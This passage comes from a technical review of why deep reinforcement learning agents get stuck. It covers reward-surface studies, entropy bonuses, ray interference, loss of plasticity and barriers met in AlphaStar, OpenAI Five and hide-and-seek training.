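In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how accurately PPO and TRPO estimate gradients. Standard implementations use about 2,000 steps of experience for each estimate. On a simulated humanoid robot, the researchers compared these estimates with an approximation of the true gradient computed from ten million steps. The estimates matched it poorly, and the match got worse as training went on. Some were unrelated to the true gradient or even pointed the opposite way, yet the agents kept improving.

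They also plotted the return around the humanoid's policy. The surface looked jagged with few episodes per point and fairly smooth with many, so some of the bumps an algorithm encounters are noise in its own measurements.

PPO and TRPO do not climb the return directly. They climb a surrogate, a formula that uses recent data from the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to predict how a changed policy would do:

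$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,A(s,a)\right]$$

where $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of an action under the old policy. Early in training, steps that raised the surrogate also raised the return. Later they often lowered it, and for PPO this happened even with several orders of magnitude more data. Real training therefore takes downhill steps, unlike the idealised learner from the introduction. A few small steps down are still a long way from crossing a wide low-reward region.

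### Flat ground and cliffs

Sullivan and colleagues plotted the reward surface around the best policy from each PPO training run in 27 environments. Easy tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, had broad peaks that often filled the whole plot. Atari games with sparse rewards had surfaces that were mostly flat or very noisy. Private Eye had a large area of zero reward with a much higher peak far away, and Pitfall was mostly flat with several deep pits.

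On Montezuma's Revenge, Solaris and Venture, the plots show better policies close to the ones training had found. These nearby peaks may be partly due to chance. On Montezuma's Revenge, the standard error of each point's estimated return averaged 65% of that return. The paper's text gives at least a million steps of play per point for the sparse-reward games, but its list of settings gives only 200,000 for Montezuma's Revenge and Venture.

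The slices along the policy gradient contained cliffs, where the return holds steady or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply. Sullivan and colleagues selected 12 policies next to a cliff and 12 others, trained each for a few more gradient steps under eight combinations of learning rate and batch size, and compared the return before and after. With A2C, the return of the policies next to a cliff fell by 0.3% to 8.5% in all eight combinations, while the return of the others rose in seven of the eight, by up to 4.4%.

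PPO's return changed by at most 0.4%, whether or not there was a cliff. The paper interprets this as PPO avoiding cliffs, but PPO also gained almost nothing where there was no cliff, so it may simply have moved very little. The experiments deliberately used badly tuned settings to make sure that steps reached the cliffs, so they don't show how often cliffs disrupt normal training.

### Noisy neighbourhoods

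A single update can ruin a good policy. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took 600 policies from runs of PPO, SAC and TD3 (a successor to DDPG) on simulated robots. They made 1,000 separate updates to each policy, always starting from the original policy but using a different batch of data, and measured the return after each update. The simulator and the tested policies were deterministic, so any difference in return came from the update.

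Some policies were much more fragile than others with the same average return. For some, up to about 10% of single updates cut the return by at least half. After such an update, the robot usually walked as well as robots whose return had not dropped until one sudden misstep, after which it fell or got stuck.

Rahn and colleagues then looked for regions of low return between policies. They took two sets of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and tested policies along the line $\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2$. For each robot they sampled 500 pairs from the same training run and 500 from different runs. They counted how often the return fell below a tenth of the worse endpoint's return.

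The return often collapsed between policies from different runs, but hardly ever between policies from the same run, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. A smaller test on four Atari games gave a similar result.

Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours and stays in one basin of the surface. This fits the idea that training doesn't cross low-reward regions, but the result would look the same if there were no such regions to cross. They leave open whether low-return barriers separate very different behaviours and whether algorithms could find those behaviours.

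### What a slice can miss

A valley on a straight line does not prove that there is a barrier. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, give a small example with two weights and the score

$$-(1-\theta_1\theta_2)^2$$

The points (−0.5, −2) and (−2, −0.5) both get the best score, 0. The point halfway between them, (−1.25, −1.25), scores −0.32, so a straight slice shows two separate peaks. But every point with $\theta_1\theta_2 = 1$ also scores 0, and these points form a curve joining the two peaks. Networks from different runs can also have different weights but perform equally well. Two of them may have learned the same gait with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their weights would then combine the weights of units that do different jobs.

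Plotting a reward surface along random directions can miss a direction in which the return rises. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, and the return rises with a slope of 0.1 along one weight and falls by half the squared distance along all the others. A random step of length 1 moves about 0.01 along that one weight, so it gains about 0.001 and loses about 0.5. Every random slice would show a peak, although a step along that one weight would improve the policy.

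Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar test in 10,000 dimensions, at a point where the objective increased in only a few directions. Neither sampling random directions nor using noisy gradients revealed them, and gradient ascent with the same noise didn't leave the point in a reasonable number of steps. A training algorithm can therefore get stuck in practice at a point that isn't a local optimum.

These errors make traps look more common than they are. If reward has no valley along a line to a better policy, then a route to that policy exists, barring measurement noise. A valley or an apparent peak rules out only one route. Even when a plot shows a route, training might not take it, because the researcher who drew the line already knew where the better policy was.

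### Entropy and the entropy bonus

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. In a situation where the policy picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, it is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln \pi(a)$$

For four actions, it runs from 1.39 for a completely even choice down to 0:

| Probabilities of the four actions | Entropy | Chance that ten tries include the fourth action |
|---|---|---|
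| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 94% |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 65% |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 10% |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% |

When a robot draws its actions from a bell curve, the entropy depends only on the curve's width.

As in the bandits with sampled updates, an action that earns several rewards by chance early in training becomes more likely, so the next batch contains fewer of the alternatives and entropy falls. This can repeat until entropy is close to zero and the policy has effectively stopped exploring. Researchers call this entropy collapse, and it also happens in language models.

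The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of the entropy to the reward at each step:

$$r_t^{\tau} = r_t + \tau\, H\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr)$$

Here $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. Ahmed and colleagues credit the idea to Williams and Peng (1991) and to Mnih and colleagues, who used it in A3C (2016) to stop the policy from settling too early. An algorithm can compute the entropy directly from the policy's action probabilities, so the bonus raises the probability of rare actions even when the agent hasn't sampled them, but only in states the agent visits.

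The two-step task from the introduction shows how a bonus can remove a local optimum. Left-left pays 0.5, right-right pays 1, and the forgetful agent goes right with the same probability $p$ at each choice. With a bonus for both choices, exact gradient ascent climbs

$$p^2 + 0.5\,(1-p)^2 + 2\tau H(p)$$

Suppose the agent starts at $p = 0.05$. Without an entropy bonus, it ends up always going left. With $\tau = 0.1$, it still gets stuck, at $p \approx 0.0075$. Above $\tau \approx 0.161$, this local optimum disappears. With $\tau = 0.17$, $p$ rises steadily to about 0.997. The agent crosses a low-reward region on the way, so its task return, excluding the bonus, falls from 0.45 to 0.33 and then rises to 0.99.

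The agent crosses the valley because the entropy bonus changes the surface it is climbing. This may or may not count as help from the designers, since an entropy bonus is a common part of the algorithm and contains no information about the task. The bonus has to be fairly large, worth up to 0.24 per episode here, and a deeper valley would require a larger one. A large bonus makes the agent prefer partly random behaviour, so designers often shrink it during training.

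### Does entropy smooth the surface?

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether entropy helps only by making agents try more actions, as many researchers had assumed. They first used a task where they could calculate the exact gradient, so the agent didn't have to sample anything. The agent starts in the top left corner of a 5-by-5 grid, with a smaller reward at the end of the route to the right and a larger one at the end of the route down. Without an entropy bonus, training from about 25% of random starting policies ended at the smaller reward. With a bonus that shrank during training, none did.

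The straight line between the two solutions crossed a sharp valley, but the agent could avoid it in this grid. Each cell has its own weights, so the agent could learn the route backwards from the larger reward, as on Deep Sea, without its return ever falling. The surface around the worse solution was extremely flat, with a negligible gradient, so the agents that got stuck were on a plateau, and the entropy bonus gave them a gradient to follow.

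Ahmed and colleagues next trained three simulated robots, using simple policies that pick each action from a bell curve of fixed width $\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ means higher entropy. To examine the surface around a policy, they moved the weights a distance $\alpha$ forwards and backwards along about 1,000 random directions $d$ and recorded the two changes in return, $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$. If the surface is roughly quadratic,

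$$\Delta^+ - \Delta^- = 2\alpha\,\nabla J \cdot d, \qquad \Delta^+ + \Delta^- = \alpha^2\, d^{\top} \mathbf{H}\, d$$

where $J$ is the return. The difference gives the slope in that direction, and the sum gives the curvature through the matrix $\mathbf{H}$ of second derivatives. A policy where both changes are negative in every direction is probably near a local optimum.

On Hopper and Walker2d (a two-legged walking robot), policies trained with high entropy ended with 2 to 8 times the reward of those trained at $\sigma = 0.1$. One poor Hopper policy looked like a local optimum when tested without randomness, since the surface curved downwards in about 84% of directions and was nearly flat in the rest. At $\sigma = 1$, almost all the curvature around the same weights was indistinguishable from noise, and reward rose all the way along a straight line from these weights to a good policy. Similar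 lines existed on Walker2d, though not for every pair of policies.

Ahmed and colleagues found no such lines on Half-Cheetah. Entropy barely changed the surface around the final policies, and all values of $\sigma$ led to similar final rewards. This exception is important because the best-known reports of local optima involve Half-Cheetah. They warn that they would have reached a different conclusion had they studied only the other two robots. They used linear policies and trained five seeds per setting.

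### Other surface studies

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found much simpler reward surfaces around trained policy networks than around plans that list the forces for every moment of a movement. Slices around the networks showed a single, almost round peak, while those for plans had more peaks or more noise as the movement got longer. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang et al., 2023) traces some failures to fractal surfaces, which stay rough however closely one zooms in.

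Recent studies have mostly looked at stability and smoothness. *Moments Matter* (2026) continues Rahn and colleagues' work and looks for a way to keep training out of noisy neighbourhoods with less computation. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) reports a smoother surface in a lunar landing task after a switch from sparse to dense reward, but it plots the policy's training loss, not its return. *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also plots losses, and finds that a policy can be poor even when its critic has a small error.

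*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how much random change to its weights a policy can tolerate before it fails a task it had solved. Policies from evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that score better, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's policies did, depending on the measure. PPO's solutions therefore sit on narrower peaks, but the width of a peak doesn't show whether there is a higher one across a region of lower reward.

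None of the four recent studies tests whether a poor policy is at a local optimum. The older measurements show more flat regions and noise than barriers. Ahmed and colleagues' poor Hopper policy is the strongest candidate for a local optimum in a standard task, but the evidence is limited to reward measured along random directions and a straight line in parameter space.

### Good and bad seeds

A random seed fixes the random numbers in a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the agent's random actions. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end very differently. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes how Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves seemed to come from different algorithms. All the papers they reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. *GzDRL* (2026) trained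 PPO on a hovering task in a simulator with no randomness of its own. Five runs with the same seed gave identical learning curves, while five runs with different seeds gave widely spread ones.

A common explanation for variation between runs is that an unlucky seed leads the agent into a local optimum. *Let's Play Again* (2019) suggests that poor starting weights or early random actions could cause this. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, tested the idea by training a DDPG-type agent to control simulated robots from camera images, using 40 seeds on each of five tasks with especially variable results. On the walking task, much of the variation came from a few runs that learned nothing in the first 500 episodes, and most of these learned nothing in the next 500 either.

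Bjorck and colleagues then trained pairs of runs that shared their starting weights and first experience but differed in all later randomness. The scores of the two runs in a pair were almost uncorrelated, so the shared start didn't determine the outcome. Replacing more and more of a good policy's actions with random ones lowered its reward only gradually, so the tasks weren't especially sensitive to mistakes. Starting with a pretrained image-processing network didn't eliminate the bad runs.

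The runs failed because of the network's last step, which uses the tanh function to squeeze each output into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of tanh is 0.79 at an input of 0.5 but only 0.0002 at an input of 5. In the failed runs, the inputs to tanh had grown so large that the network's outputs stayed close to −1 or 1, and almost no gradient reached the weights. All the runs seemed to begin this way, but most escaped. The failed runs were still trying varied actions because the agent adds its exploration noise after the tanh step.

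These agents were stuck because the gradient was tiny. Matheron and colleagues' DDPG agents had also drifted to extreme actions, but in their case the critic's estimate was flat.

The most effective single fix was to scale the vector entering the network's final layer to a fixed length, which keeps the inputs to tanh from growing too large. Together with other changes, including one to the critic for sparse-reward tasks, it cut the average standard deviation between runs to less than a third of its original value across 21 tasks and raised the average reward. Bjorck and colleagues studied only one family of agents, and the tanh problem cannot explain bad seeds in agents that choose from a list of actions.

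## Experiments that separate finding reward from learning from it

A stuck agent may never produce good episodes, or it may produce them and fail to learn from them. To tell these problems apart, researchers have compared agents' best episodes with their usual ones. They have also changed one part of training at a time to see whether a stuck agent starts improving again.

### Best episodes and usual episodes

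*Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) compares the average return of an agent's learned policy with the returns of the best episodes the agent ever played. A large gap suggests that the agent found good behaviour but can't repeat it reliably. A small gap means that the policy already does about as well as anything the agent has tried, so the agent needs new experience to improve.

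In a game without randomness, the best experience is simply the best single episode, because replaying its actions gives the same score again. For other games, Berseth averaged the top 5% of episodes, taken either from the whole of training or only from recent play. To combine games with different scoring, Berseth used the fraction

$$\frac{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{policy}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{start}}}$$

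where $V_{\text{best}}$ is the return of the best experience, $V_{\text{policy}}$ that of the learned policy and $V_{\text{start}}$ that of the untrained one. A value of 0 means that the policy matches its best experience, and a value of 1 means that it is no better than before training.

Berseth ran DQN and PPO with four seeds each on tasks including Atari games, MinAtar (simplified versions of Atari games), the survival game Craftax and simulated robots. The return of the best experience was typically two to three times the learned policy's average. On five games chosen to represent all of Atari, the gap was about 0.68 of the best episodes' return, so the agents averaged only about a third of that return. On Montezuma's Revenge, the policy's average stayed near zero although the agent regularly produced much better episodes. On Half-Cheetah there was almost no gap, and the agent achieved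 a high return.

The gap grew when Berseth added a random network distillation bonus, even though the bonus raised returns. It also grew with larger networks, on both Atari and Half-Cheetah. Berseth concludes that deep reinforcement learning is often limited by how well networks learn from experience, and that better exploration makes this limit matter more.

However, the top 5% of episodes are partly lucky. If a policy's returns follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, its top 5% average about 203. The policy would show a twofold gap even if all the variation came from randomness in the game and it had nothing left to learn. Berseth acknowledged that the measure may overestimate the gap, and checked it on MinAtar games without randomness. The gap remained, but part of it came from DQN's occasional random actions during play. Without these actions, the policy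 came close to its top 5% of episodes on MinAtar Breakout.

A misleading gradient can also produce a gap. In the two-step task from the introduction, left-left gives a reward of 0.5 and right-right gives 1. If the forgetful agent goes right with probability 0.3 at each choice, its average reward is 0.335, but 9% of its episodes receive the full 1, so the average over its top 5% of episodes is about three times its overall average. The policy gradient still pushes the agent towards left-left, even though it often samples the better behaviour.

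This agent's gap would soon close, though. By the time it goes right only 1% of the time, its average is 0.49 and almost none of its recent episodes earn more than 0.5. Berseth found that the gap usually persisted with more training, and that on Atari it was about as large for recent episodes as for all episodes. That pattern fits an agent that keeps finding good behaviour without learning it, or one whose returns vary by luck, better than one that has settled into a local optimum.

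### A new agent at the plateau

In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) trained Rainbow, a successor to DQN, on Montezuma's Revenge with a novelty bonus. The agent quickly reached 6,600 points and then stopped improving. They then trained a new agent with its own network, starting every episode from the position where the original agent had stalled. The new agent reliably got past the plateau, and its highest score was 14,500.

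The original agent's stored experience already included play beyond the plateau, so it had not simply failed to explore. Neither longer training nor a larger network got it past 6,600 points. Fedus and colleagues attribute the plateau to interference, in which learning one thing makes a shared network worse at another. Training the original agent on later rooms worsened its play in the earlier rooms, which it had to get through to reach the later ones.

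The new agent made progress whether its network started from random weights or from a copy of the original agent's weights, so the copied network could still learn. Unlike the original, it no longer had to keep performing well in the earlier rooms.

The experiment also shows that the task has a route past the plateau that gives up no reward. A player that used the original agent up to the saved position and the new agent from there on would never score below the original agent, because a player of Montezuma's Revenge can't lose points.

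A single network may still be stuck at a local optimum that the task alone would not create. This happens if every small weight change that helps in later rooms does more harm in earlier ones. Fedus and colleagues did not measure the return around the stalled weights, so their results can't rule this out.

Their experiment also changed two things at once. The new agent had separate weights, and it started closer to the unsolved part of the game, as in the backward algorithm, so it got far more practice there. The original agent had good episodes in its memory, which is evidence against a shortage of experience, but it may still have had less experience than the new one.

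Fedus and colleagues repeated the experiment across Atari, starting each new agent from the point where an episode of the original agent had reached its highest score:

| Change to the original agent | Median change in score |
|---|---|
| New Rainbow agent from the highest-scoring point | +25% |
| New Rainbow agent from a varied set of such points | +11.9% |
| Original Rainbow agent, trained twice as long | +3.3% |
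| Rainbow agent with twice the network capacity | +7.4% |
| New DQN agent from the highest-scoring point | +17% |

The paper's appendix gives no median improvement for the larger network. The new Rainbow agents improved on 75% of games, including simple ones such as Breakout. Some of this gain could come from the restart itself, because even an agent that learned nothing would get another attempt at the part where the episode went wrong. But the advantage widened during training, which suggests the new agents were also learning.

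To look for interference directly, the researchers divided each game into segments by score, trained the network on one segment, and measured how its prediction errors changed on the others. In Pong, training on one segment generally reduced the errors everywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors on all the others. In Breakout, training on later segments worsened predictions for earlier ones more than the reverse.

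### Ray interference

Fedus and colleagues were testing a hypothesis from *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019), which showed how shared weights can produce long plateaus even in a tiny problem. In that problem, an agent faces one of two contexts and chooses between two arms. The reward is 1 for choosing arm 1 in context 1 or arm 2 in context 2, and 0 otherwise.

Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of choosing the right arm in each context. Each context has its own weight, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$, and a third weight $\theta_3$ favours arm 1 in both:

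$$J_1 = \sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_3), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(\theta_2 - \theta_3)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The gradients with respect to the three weights are

$$\nabla J_1 = J_1(1-J_1)\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \nabla J_2 = J_2(1-J_2)\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\\-1\end{bmatrix}$$

Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Here the two vectors have a dot product of −1 and each has length $\sqrt 2$, so the interference is $-1/2$ whatever the weights are.

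Training follows the gradient of $J_1 + J_2$. Writing $g_1 = J_1(1-J_1)$ and $g_2 = J_2(1-J_2)$, the two probabilities change at the rates

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = g_1(2g_1 - g_2), \qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt} = g_2(2g_2 - g_1)$$

$J_1$ falls whenever $g_2$ is more than twice $g_1$. Near the start of training, when both probabilities are small, the agent therefore gets worse in context 1 if it is more than twice as good in context 2 as in context 1. If the starting points are close to zero and spread evenly in all directions, the agent begins by getting worse in one of the contexts about 59% of the time.

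The sum of the two rates is $g_1^2 + g_2^2 + (g_1-g_2)^2$. This is positive unless both $g_1$ and $g_2$ are zero, so the total return rises except at the four corners, where each probability is 0 or 1 and training can stop. The corner (0, 0) repels the agent, and (1, 1) is the best policy. The other two corners are saddle points, which attract the agent from some directions and repel it in others. At (0, 1), the agent has mastered context 2 and always fails in context 1. The agent approaches this corner if $J_1$ is exactly 0, because $J_2$ then moves towards 1. It moves away if $J_2$ is exactly 1, because $J_1$ then grows at the rate $2g_1^2$.

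An agent that passes close to this corner takes a long time to leave, because $g_1$ is tiny and its square is smaller still. Progress is slowest where $J_1 + J_2 = 1$, and the total return there rises at the rate

$$2J_1^2(1-J_1)^2$$

This is 0.125 when $J_1 = 0.5$ but only 0.0002 when $J_1 = 0.01$.

Suppose an agent starts with $J_1 = 0.05$ and $J_2 = 0.15$. According to these equations, $J_2$ reaches one half after about 5 units of time, while $J_1$ drops below 0.007. The total return then stays close to 1, out of a possible 2, for most of the run, and $J_1$ doesn't reach one half until about 190 units. An agent that started at 0.1 in both contexts would reach one half in both after about 13 units.

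### Why the supervised version has no plateau

In a supervised version of the problem, the learner is always told which arm is right and increases $\ln J_1 + \ln J_2$. The interference is still $-1/2$. But the gradient of $\ln J_1$ is $\nabla J_1$ divided by $J_1$, so it doesn't shrink as $J_1$ gets small. Near the corner (0, 1), $J_1$ grows at a rate of about $2J_1$ instead of $2J_1^2$.

The missing factor of $J_1$ comes from sampling, because the reinforcement learner receives a reward in context 1 only when it picks the right arm, which happens with probability $J_1$. A learner that is bad at context 1 therefore gets little useful data about it. Schaul and colleagues call this link between performance and learning speed "coupling". They proved that the supervised learner's progress only slows as it approaches the solution, so it never stalls and then speeds up again.

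Solving the equations for the same starting point shows how much each ingredient contributes:

| How the agent learns | Lowest value of $J_1$ | Time until $J_1$ reaches one half |
|---|---|---|
| From its own choices, with the shared weight | 0.0065 | About 190 |
| From its own choices, without the shared weight | 0.05 (the start) | About 25 |
| From the right answers, with the shared weight | 0.05 (the start) | About 3.4 |

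Schaul and colleagues tested the same ingredients in many simulated runs with sampled updates, starting from a total return of 0.2. About 20% of the ordinary on-policy runs crossed a very flat plateau, where the return rose at a rate of $10^{-5}$ or less. Even a plateau with a rate of about $10^{-4}$ makes learning ten times slower than it is from a balanced start. They could eliminate the problem either by removing interference, with separate networks or separate weights for each context, or by removing the coupling, with random exploration or supervised learning.

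With eight contexts, the agent typically learned roughly three of them first, then the rest one at a time. Successive plateaus grew exponentially longer. Making the network deeper or wider did not qualitatively change this pattern.

In ray interference, the agent gets stuck because the gradient is tiny, and training made it smaller by first improving the other context. The total return rises throughout, so ray interference doesn't involve a low-reward region.

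The derivation covers only a bandit, and Schaul and colleagues say that plateaus do not occur everywhere in deep reinforcement learning. They suggest that some common techniques may already reduce the problem by accident. The Rainbow agent on Montezuma's Revenge also differs from their bandit learner because it trains on stored experience, which should weaken the coupling. But Fedus and colleagues conclude that stored experience is not enough to prevent interference in Atari games. *POPE* reports interference between easy and hard problems when training a language model.

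### When a network stops learning

Interference affects what a network already knows, but a network can also lose its ability to learn new things, which is called loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with PPO on a simulated ant-like robot that had to move forwards as fast and efficiently as possible. The task stayed the same for 50 million steps, but PPO's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode.

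Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. In a common type of network, an inactive unit passes back no gradient, so ordinary training can't easily revive it. The weights also grew steadily, and the remaining units became less diverse.

This agent had learned to walk well and then lost the ability, so its failure did not begin with a lack of sampled reward. The collapse also shows that reward can fall a long way during real training. PPO kept training through tens of millions of steps of low reward without recovering.

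Dohare and colleagues warn that learning ability is hard to study in reinforcement learning, because an agent that learns badly also collects worse data. They therefore ran a test that needed no exploration. A network learned to tell two kinds of image apart, then two others, and so on through thousands of equally difficult tasks. It classified up to 88% of test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network, or worse, depending on the step size. Because the network was given its data and the tasks were equally difficult, it must have become worse at learning.

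A related problem is primacy bias, in which an agent's network fits its earliest experience too closely and then learns less from what comes later. Both problems can make an agent seem to have nothing left to discover.

### Repairing the network

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a very small number of units during training. The algorithm keeps a running average of each unit's output size multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Units with a low average contribute little to the rest of the network. The algorithm gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the reset doesn't disturb what the network has already learned. It doesn't reset new units again until they have had time to become useful.

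In one image experiment, continual backpropagation replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. On the ant task, PPO with continual backpropagation and a small penalty on large weights kept improving through all 50 million steps. The method adds no reward and no information about walking. The penalty alone reduced the collapse, but it made the weights too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour.

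*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) gives PPO a limited extra reward based on statistics from the agent's best episodes. The method scored higher on average than a matched PPO agent across 49 Atari games, without an additional network or repeated training on old episodes. This average gain doesn't show how many agents the method helped escape local optima. The paper describes the method as a starting point for deciding when an agent should learn from its own experience.

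### How much of the record is unlearned reward

Several failures from earlier sections are also consistent with agents failing to learn from reward in their data. Matheron and colleagues gave their stuck DDPG agents data from the optimal policy, and the agents still did not recover. Popov and colleagues' agent seemed unable to place a brick that was already in its gripper until the researchers increased the number of network updates. Ecoffet and colleagues' robot arm grasped the object but could not learn to do so reliably. The researchers did not show in any of these cases that the agent had to pass through worse behaviour to improve.

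A smaller group of experiments gives the best evidence for a low-reward region. Popov and colleagues' other agent held its brick because trying to stack it would have reduced its reward. Lehman and Stanley's deceptive maze penalised the early part of the right route, but they designed it to do so. In Montezuma's Revenge, saving keys means giving up immediate points. That trade-off probably doesn't explain the plateau at 6,600 points, since the new agent got past the plateau from the position the original had reached.

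Among the stuck agents that researchers have tested for a cause, learning failures and tiny gradients therefore seem more common than low-reward regions. But researchers choose which failures to investigate, and the Atari evidence has the confounds described above. The comparison also leaves out the best-known cases, such as the Half-Cheetah that wriggles on its back. Berseth's Half-Cheetah agents reached high returns, so their small gap isn't evidence about that failure. A useful test would add episodes of good running to the wriggling cheetah's training data. If it still didn't learn to run, a lack of good experience could not be the whole explanation. Measuring the return of policies between wriggling and running would then show whether a low-reward region lay in the way.

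## Large training runs that got past a barrier

An agent that gets stuck in a small experiment might escape with thousands of times more play. DeepMind and OpenAI have trained agents on complex games at very large scale, and their papers describe barriers that the agents eventually got past. In nearly every case, though, the developers had also changed the task, the data or the opponents.

### AlphaStar and the human replays

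In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. DeepMind's agent, AlphaStar, receives a reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a low-reward region in the game. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it starts building aircraft and uses them clumsily. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and fly them well. The researchers inferred this region by reasoning about the game and did not measure it.

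AlphaStar used recordings of human games to get past the exploration problem in StarCraft II. A network first learned to imitate 971,000 games by players in the top 22%, and reinforcement learning started from that network. During reinforcement learning, the agent was penalized when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network. It also sometimes earned extra reward for following the strategy of a randomly chosen human game, such as the order in which the player built things.

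The researchers added these uses of human data one at a time and rated each agent by its results against a fixed set of opponents:

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting away from it | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

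On this scale, a program that never acts has a rating of 0, and the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent has a rating of 418. Self-play without human games produced an agent weaker than that opponent.

AlphaStar started from a network trained to imitate human players, which could already build every unit in StarCraft II. Although this put the agent past the barrier, reinforcement learning added only 84 Elo points until the researchers also penalised it for drifting from that network. Vinyals and colleagues say that human data keeps many styles of play in use throughout training.

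These comparisons used one map, one pairing of the game's races and 10 billion steps. In the main run, each agent trained for 44 days at about 50,000 steps per second, or roughly 190 billion steps if the two counts are comparable. An agent without human data might have improved with that much training, but nobody has reported trying it.

Changing the opponents also helped. An agent that trains only against its latest self can cycle, learning to beat one strategy while forgetting how to beat another. DeepMind trained a league of agents, including "exploiters" that only looked for weaknesses in the others. Adding exploiters that targeted the main agents raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding exploiters that targeted the whole league raised it to 1,824.

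The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, while the network trained only by imitation ranked above 84%. The league's contribution can't be separated from that of human data, because the league began only with agents trained by imitation (DeepMind, 2019).

### OpenAI Five and Roshan

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system OpenAI trained to play Dota 2, a game between two teams of five "heroes". It learned with PPO and without data from human games, playing 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. The run lasted ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a day at a million billion operations per second). OpenAI Five then beat the world champions and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

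The designers also helped it by rewarding it for gathering resources as well as for winning, scripting some decisions such as which items to buy, and using an entropy bonus.

One barrier was Roshan, a powerful creature that waits at a fixed place on the map. Early agents could not beat him, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they had learned never to approach him. To fix this, the researchers set Roshan's health to a random value between zero and full in each training game.

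Suppose that agents get a reward of 1 for beating Roshan and −1 for losing to him, and that early in training they win only when he has less than a fifth of his health. If he always has full health, every attack earns −1, so training makes attacks rarer until the agents stop attacking. If his health is uniformly random, they can beat him in one game out of five, and because they can see his health, they can learn to attack only when it is low. As they improve, attacking has a positive expected reward at higher and higher levels of health.

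In unmodified Dota 2, agents learn early in training not to attack the monster Roshan, because they are too weak to kill him and attacking lowers their reward. Once they are strong enough to gain by attacking, they no longer try, so they never discover the reward. Randomizing Roshan's health makes him weak enough in some games that agents can benefit from attacking at each stage of training. Berner and colleagues give this as their reason for the change but don't report a test of training without it.

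The researchers did test their remedy for another barrier. At one stage, the five heroes stayed together in a single lane (one of three paths between the bases) and fought any opponents they met. This earned more reward in the short term but lost the team the resources of the other lanes, and the paper calls it "a large local minimum". The researchers began assigning heroes to random lanes and penalising them for leaving. When they later compared training with and without lane assignments, they found little difference and acknowledged that the assignments may not have been necessary.

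The agents without lane assignments may have left a local optimum without the remedy designed for it. But the comparison includes only overall skill, not whether these agents ever grouped together, so they may never have entered the local optimum.

### Hide-and-seek

Opponents that learn can remove a local optimum by making the agent's current strategy fail. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated play area with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders get a reward of 1 at each step if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. The agents get no reward for touching objects.

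In all three runs, the agents went through the same six strategies:

1. The seekers chase and the hiders run away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers use ramps to climb in.
4. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the area before building.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter, a trick that the simulated physics allows.
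6. The hiders lock every box before they build.

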